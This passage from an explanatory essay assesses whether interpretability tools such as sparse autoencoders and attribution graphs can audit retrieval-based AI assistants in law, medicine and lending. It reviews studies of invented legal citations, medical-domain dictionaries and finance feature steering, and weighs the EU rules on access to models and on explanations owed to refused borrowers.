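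Retrieval seems to have helped, but much less than some of the vendors' marketing implied. The researchers tested the products in 2024, so the rates are probably out of date, but the kinds of error are still informative. One answer from Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, although the Supreme Court had overruled that case in 2022. The test appears in many real judgments, so a citation for it can be genuine even though the law has changed.

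A newer experiment had more favourable results. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned law students to use Vincent AI (which retrieves legal documents), OpenAI's o1-preview model, or no AI. Students using Vincent AI made about as many invented claims as students without AI, while those using o1-preview made more. These error rates come from finished work that the students could correct, so they aren't comparable with error rates for a tool's raw answers.

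All of this evidence is about the tools' written answers. No published study appears to have used an SAE or a transcoder to trace an answer from a commercial legal tool, and outsiders couldn't easily do so because the vendors don't release the models' weights.

### Medicine: dictionaries trained on exam questions

Clinical tests of retrieval also mostly examine outputs, and the two described here did not look at features. *ClashEval* altered drug doses in reference pages and recorded whether models' answers changed to match. *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) checked citations and found that about 30 per cent of GPT-4o's statements lacked support in the sources it cited, even when it could search the web.

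Work on features has instead aimed for dictionaries that capture more medical concepts. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs using only medical text, on one layer of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. They argue that a dictionary trained on general text uses most of its limited number of features for common patterns, leaving few for specialised ones.

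In earlier work at Anthropic, Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but a dictionary with 34 million features contained features for only about 60 per cent of them. A rare drug interaction could be missing from a dictionary in the same way, even if the model can describe it.

The medical collection had about 195,000 question-and-answer examples and 50 million tokens. The new SAEs explained 15 to 20 per cent more of the variance in the model's activations than Gemma Scope's general ones. The share of variance explained is:

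1 − Var(x − x̂) / Var(x)

For example, if a general SAE explained 70 per cent of the variance and a medical one explained 20 per cent more than that, the medical one would explain 84 per cent. The unexplained part would fall by almost half, from 30 to 16 per cent. That is a useful gain, but the remaining 16 per cent could still include information that affects a dose.

O'Neill and colleagues also studied the SAE's error, the part of the activation it fails to reconstruct. They fitted a linear map to predict this error from the original activation. If the map predicts the error well, the SAE has probably missed directions that it could have learned. The medical SAEs' errors were less predictable, and the researchers conclude that SAEs of reasonable size can learn all the features a field requires. This conclusion is too strong, because the test shows only that fewer simple directions remain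 in the error. It doesn't show that the rest of the error is irrelevant to clinical answers, or that each important concept has its own feature.

#### Whether this would help a hospital

About 94 per cent of the examples came from one set of medical entrance exam questions, which are quite different from the patient notes, laboratory tables and long guidelines that a hospital assistant reads. Training also used 49 million tokens, nearly the size of the whole collection, so the SAE may already have been trained on much of the medical text available for testing. A hospital would want the comparison repeated on its own records before choosing a medical dictionary over a general one.

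The feature labels raise similar doubts. Some are clearly medical, such as "infectious mononucleosis", which scored a perfect 1.00 at predicting where its feature was active. But the label for Gemma Scope's feature for the word "often" scored 0.98, so a label can be accurate without being clinically useful.

Another highly rated feature in the medical dictionary, the "lapse feature", scored 0.97. Its examples include a prolapsed mitral valve in the heart and a prolapsed uterus. These conditions have little in common except part of their names, so the feature probably detects a piece of a word. If an auditor relabelled it "prolapse" and found it in a trace about a heart patient, the trace would look more medical than it is.

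The experiments involved no retrieved documents, and the researchers leave the use of these features in circuits to future work, so we don't know whether a medical dictionary makes it easier to trace a dose to a patient's record. This is worth trying, particularly with a transcoder.

### Finance: credit, bias and a trigger for retrieval

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2025) tried SAEs on several financial tasks, using Gemma models and Gemma Scope dictionaries. Both work at Barclays, though the paper's views are their own.

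#### Credit risk

The researchers named features by steering one at a time on the letter X, asking the model for "the meaning of the word 'X'", and using its description as the label. Feature 471 produced a description of credit and financial risk. Feature 2691 produced "to give, yield, or produce", with a mention of providing information or entertainment, but the researchers still list it as related to finance. This method is quick, but a person still has to interpret the description, and may see finance because they are looking for it.

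They then steered feature 471 while the model rated sentences from news about companies on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. People had labelled the same sentences by how the news affected a company's financial health. Correct ratings of "very positive" rose from 654 to 953. The number of neutral sentences that the model rated "somewhat positive" fell from 132 to 36.

These are large changes, and the labelled test set makes this the strongest experiment in the paper. However, it compares the steered model only with the unsteered one. Tatsat and Shater suggest that steering could replace an instruction to analyse the text from a credit-risk perspective, but they don't test that instruction. They also don't test random features, which would have been a useful control. The result shows that a feature can improve ratings, but not why the model gave a particular rating.

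#### Biased language in loan files

For bias, they looked for features that respond to statements about gender, marital status and ethnicity. They calculated what percentage of the active features were bias-related and flagged a text when the figure was too high. The paper shows five invented examples:

| Text | Bias ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single mother with irregular income, so high risk | 0.41 | Flagged |
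| Men are more responsible with repayments than women | 0.40 | Flagged |
| Loan denied because of high default rates among female entrepreneurs | 0.36 | Flagged |
| Stable job and good credit score, approval recommended | 0.28 | Not flagged |
| Assessed on income and debt-to-income ratio | 0.25 | Not flagged |

The five sentences are ranked in the right order, but they are far too few to estimate the method's error rate. The last sentence contains nothing about gender or family but still scored 0.25, so the features must respond to much besides bias.

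A more basic problem is that the method examines language. If a model treated women's applications worse but explained each refusal in neutral terms, these features might never reach the threshold. Changing the applicant's sex in the file and rerunning the model would test for unequal treatment directly.

#### Invented answers

The paper's only experiment with retrieval used features to decide when the model should retrieve documents. The researchers chose features for financial terms and financial news, and divided their activation by the total activation of all features. If the share fell below 20 per cent, the system searched a database of company filings and financial documents.

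They demonstrate it with one question about the deadline for filing Form 8-K, which US companies use to report major events. Without retrieval, the model gave a typical deadline of four business days. With retrieval, it gave the same deadline, added some exceptions and cited a Securities and Exchange Commission rule. The second answer is easier to check, but the first already gave the main deadline, so the example doesn't show the method detecting an invented answer. The researchers report no error rate.

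The trigger also relies on features for financial terms, which show that a text is about finance but not that it is accurate. An answer that confidently gives an invented deadline could easily exceed the 20 per cent threshold and never trigger a search. Features that respond to a mismatch between the answer and the retrieved passages, like those in RAGLens, would be more relevant once there are passages to compare with.

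*InterpDetect*, a study of answers about financial reports, is a better test of source use in finance because the model was given a document to draw on for every answer.

| Field | Study | Did the model answer from documents? | Did the study use SAE features? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | *Hallucination-Free?* | Yes, in the commercial tools | No |
| Law | *AI-Powered Lawyering* | Yes, in one of the two tools | No |
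| Medicine | *ClashEval* | Yes, supplied by the researchers | No |
| Medicine | O'Neill and colleagues | No | Yes |
| Finance | *InterpDetect* | Yes, supplied by the researchers | No |
| Finance | Tatsat and Shater | Only for the Form 8-K question | Yes |

Only the study in the last row combined features with retrieval. It used the features to decide whether to retrieve, and they didn't show which document the answer came from.

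### What gets in the way

#### Closed models

A hospital or lender usually rents its model and can't see the activations. The European Commission's AI Office has more power over the AI systems it supervises directly. It can order a company to provide access to them and explain them, and it can bring in independent experts. The EU regulation doesn't mention features or activations, so it isn't clear how much of a system's internals that access would cover.

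A patient or borrower has no comparable power. A deployer could try to negotiate for it, for example through a contract that requires the vendor to run specified traces when something goes wrong. The deployer would then depend on the vendor's choice of dictionary, so the contract should also require the vendor to report the unexplained error and the controls.

#### Updates

A dictionary describes one version of a model. After the vendor retrains the model, the direction that represented "reduced kidney function" may mean something slightly different, or the model may compute the dose differently. A trace from the earlier version is still evidence about that version's answers, but the auditor has to repeat the tests before applying it to answers from the retrained model.

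Updates can also have legal consequences. A high-risk system already on the market when the new duties begin is exempt from them unless its design changes significantly, in which case the provider must comply in full. The recital explaining this rule doesn't specify whether replacing the language model counts as a significant change, although it changes almost everything relevant to tracing.

The hospital can prepare by saving the full prompt, the retrieved passages, the exact output and the model version for every answer. If the vendor also keeps the old weights, an auditor can build attribution graphs months later, and only for disputed answers. This takes much less computation than tracing every answer as the assistant gives it. The automatic logs under Article 12 would be a natural place for these records.

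#### Labels and error

Language models write most feature labels, so a trace may depend on one model's guess about another, and the auditor has to check that guess on new records. Error nodes are harder to deal with. If 30 per cent of the influence on a dose runs through unexplained error, the auditor can't assume that this share divides between the sources in the same way as the other 70 per cent, because all 30 per cent could come from the model's memory.

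#### Outdated sources

Suppose the hospital lowered the dose limit for patients with reduced kidney function from 20 mg to 15 mg last month, but the old guideline is still in the database. The assistant retrieves it, applies it correctly and answers 20 mg. The patient would get too much of the drug even though the answer is grounded, the citation is faithful, and a trace could give a perfectly faithful explanation.

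Examining the model can't reveal this error, because the model used the text it received correctly. The *Casey* answer may have been an example, if the tool retrieved an old judgment, or the old rule may have come from the model's training. A trace could help distinguish these causes, which is useful because the first calls for a better database and the second for a different model or prompt. To find the error, though, someone has to compare the document with the current law or guideline. In the Form 8-K example, the question was about current requirements, but the cited rule dates from 2004. Much of it may still apply, but the reader can't tell from the citation alone.

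### The case for traces in an internal audit

Internal auditors can use evidence that would not help the public, because they can read a technical report, ask for another experiment and accept an uncertain result. They may also need to know how the assistant reached its answer. For example, a test on kidney patients alone would not reveal that an assistant copies the only dose in the input.

Suppose a loan assistant reads an application, advises against the loan, and writes that the applicant's income is irregular. In the attribution graph, an auditor finds that a feature labeled "single mother" contributes as much to the refusal as the income does. The label could be wrong, or the dictionary could have mixed two concepts in one feature. To test the finding, the auditor can replace "single mother" with "applicant" in several hundred files and count how many recommendations change.

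The rerun is the stronger evidence here, and an experienced auditor would probably have tried it without a graph. Traces are most valuable when they reveal a factor nobody would have thought of. They also fit the older bank guidance reasonably well, because a bank can judge a model's design better if it understands how the model reaches a decision than if it has only seen accurate outputs.

The main objections are cost and reliability. The tests require access to the model, time and people who understand the controls, and they could still leave many answers unresolved. A bank with a limited budget would do better to save its inputs and run changed versions of them first, then reserve traces for failures it can't explain.

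### Auditing the interpretability claims themselves

Auditors who rely on a trace need a way to judge it, but Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that the field has no agreed procedure for doing so. They point to two peer-reviewed studies that gave conflicting explanations of the same behaviour in a neural network. A hospital that had read only one of them would not have known that its explanation was disputed. A third study later found that both were partly right, but that their methods made them impossible to compare.

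One proposal is a public platform where researchers can post replications, failed attempts and criticism of particular experiments at any time after publication. The community would use these discussions to develop short guidelines that professional auditors could adopt. One draft guideline for sparse dictionaries is to check how often a feature fails to activate when its concept is present, and to use interventions to test whether another feature has absorbed that concept.

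The proposal includes an imaginary audit of a model that reads short descriptions of patients and decides whether they might be having a heart attack. Researchers claim to have found the components responsible for its decisions. The auditors reproduce the results and find no problems with the altered prompts, but they notice that the study measured only the probability of the label "urgent".

An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose the model can write "urgent", "non-urgent" or something else, with logits of 1, 1 and 2. The probability of "urgent" is e¹ / (e¹ + e¹ + e²), or 21 per cent. If the researchers restore a component and the logit for "something else" drops to 0, the probability of "urgent" rises to 42 per cent. But "urgent" and "non-urgent" still have the same logit, so the component has made the model more likely to give one of the two labels without helping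 it choose between them.

In the imaginary audit, several components looked important when measured by probability but had almost no effect, or even a negative effect, on the difference between the two logits. The auditors rejected the central claim and asked for a new study. The same check applies to the logits of "20" and "40" in the dosing answer.

Lan and colleagues also want software that records what each claim depends on. The claim "the assistant used the kidney finding" might depend on a test of the feature's label, a swap with random controls, and the assumption that the hospital still uses the same model. If the vendor updates the model, the software would mark the claim as doubtful and alert anyone relying on it. This would be a practical way to handle traces made before an update, and a hospital could start by recording the dependencies in a spreadsheet.

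The rest of the proposal is less certain. The platform would need many researchers to check work unpaid, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they don't have these users yet. They also worry that a study could pass a checklist and appear rigorous when it isn't, so they want guidelines to be one consideration among several. Most of them work at one company, Martian, and a standard that regulators rely on would need wider support. Even so, agreed minimum checks would be clearly better than letting each vendor decide what counts as a good trace.

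### Why a trace is a poor reason to give someone

Someone refused a loan has different needs from an auditor. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. A borrower can dispute a missed payment with a bank statement but has no way to dispute the activation of a sparse autoencoder feature.

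Simplifying the trace would make it readable but add another risk. If the lender replaced feature 471 with the reason "credit risk", that reason would be too vague to contest. It would also depend on a label that a model wrote. If the label were wrong, the lender would be giving a false reason, which the US rules and the EU Court's ruling both forbid.

A trace also accounts for only part of the decision. It covers the words the assistant wrote, but the decision may also involve a cut-off in the bank's policy, a separate credit score and an employee who read the recommendation. Article 86 requires an explanation of the system's role in the whole procedure, which a graph of the language model does not contain.

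A lender that keeps the trace from the borrower could choose a convenient reason for its decision, particularly if no one else has access to the model. Rather than showing the borrower the trace, it is better to let a regulator or court inspect the technical evidence, as the EU Court's ruling allows when a company claims trade secrecy, and to give the borrower a reason that the lender has tested. In the loan example, the lender might say, "We refused your application because our records show two missed payments in March. Without them, we would have approved it." The borrower can check whether the payments were missed, and the lender can check whether they changed the decision by removing them from the records and running the whole procedure again.
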